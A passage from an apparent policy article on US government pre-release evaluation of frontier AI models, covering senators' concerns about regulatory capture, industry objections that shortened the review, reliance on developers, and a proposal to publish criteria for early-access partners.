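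The problem will also outlast this administration. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned before the June order that any regulatory choke point would eventually become a tool of political power for whoever inherited it. A Democratic president could use the same unpublished criteria to favour different companies.

Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees, is harder to recognise. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, Senators Warren and Blumenthal described a May plan for a mandatory 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users, under which the government could have blocked models with unacceptable risks. The senators cited news reports that officials made the system voluntary and narrower after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and that, after Mark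 Zuckerberg and Elon Musk complained to Trump, officials cut the review window to 30 days.

If this is right, the companies got much of what they wanted. That alone doesn't prove capture, since 135 days of testing would have long delayed defenders' access to new models, and officials may have found the companies' objections convincing. It would be more worrying if officials had heard only from the companies. The two senators therefore asked whether officials had consulted independent evaluators, academics, consumer groups or the operators of critical infrastructure. They also requested a 31-question survey that the National Cyber Director's office had reportedly sent to the industry, along with the companies' answers.

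The government also depends on developers for much of the review. Developers supply the unreleased models and explain how they work, and Anthropic has also promised staff and computing power. An official who expects to need OpenAI's engineers again may hesitate to tell the company that it should delay a launch. More money for CAISI would help because its own testers could then do more of the work.

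Publishing the criteria for early-access partners would be much easier. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST write them, after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA, and base them on what an organisation does. For example, companies might qualify if they maintain software used by many hospitals and have enough staff to repair the flaws they find. The government could still keep the list of partners confidential, so thieves wouldn't learn whom to target. But if a software company met the criteria and didn't get access, the company and its senator could cite the criteria when asking why.
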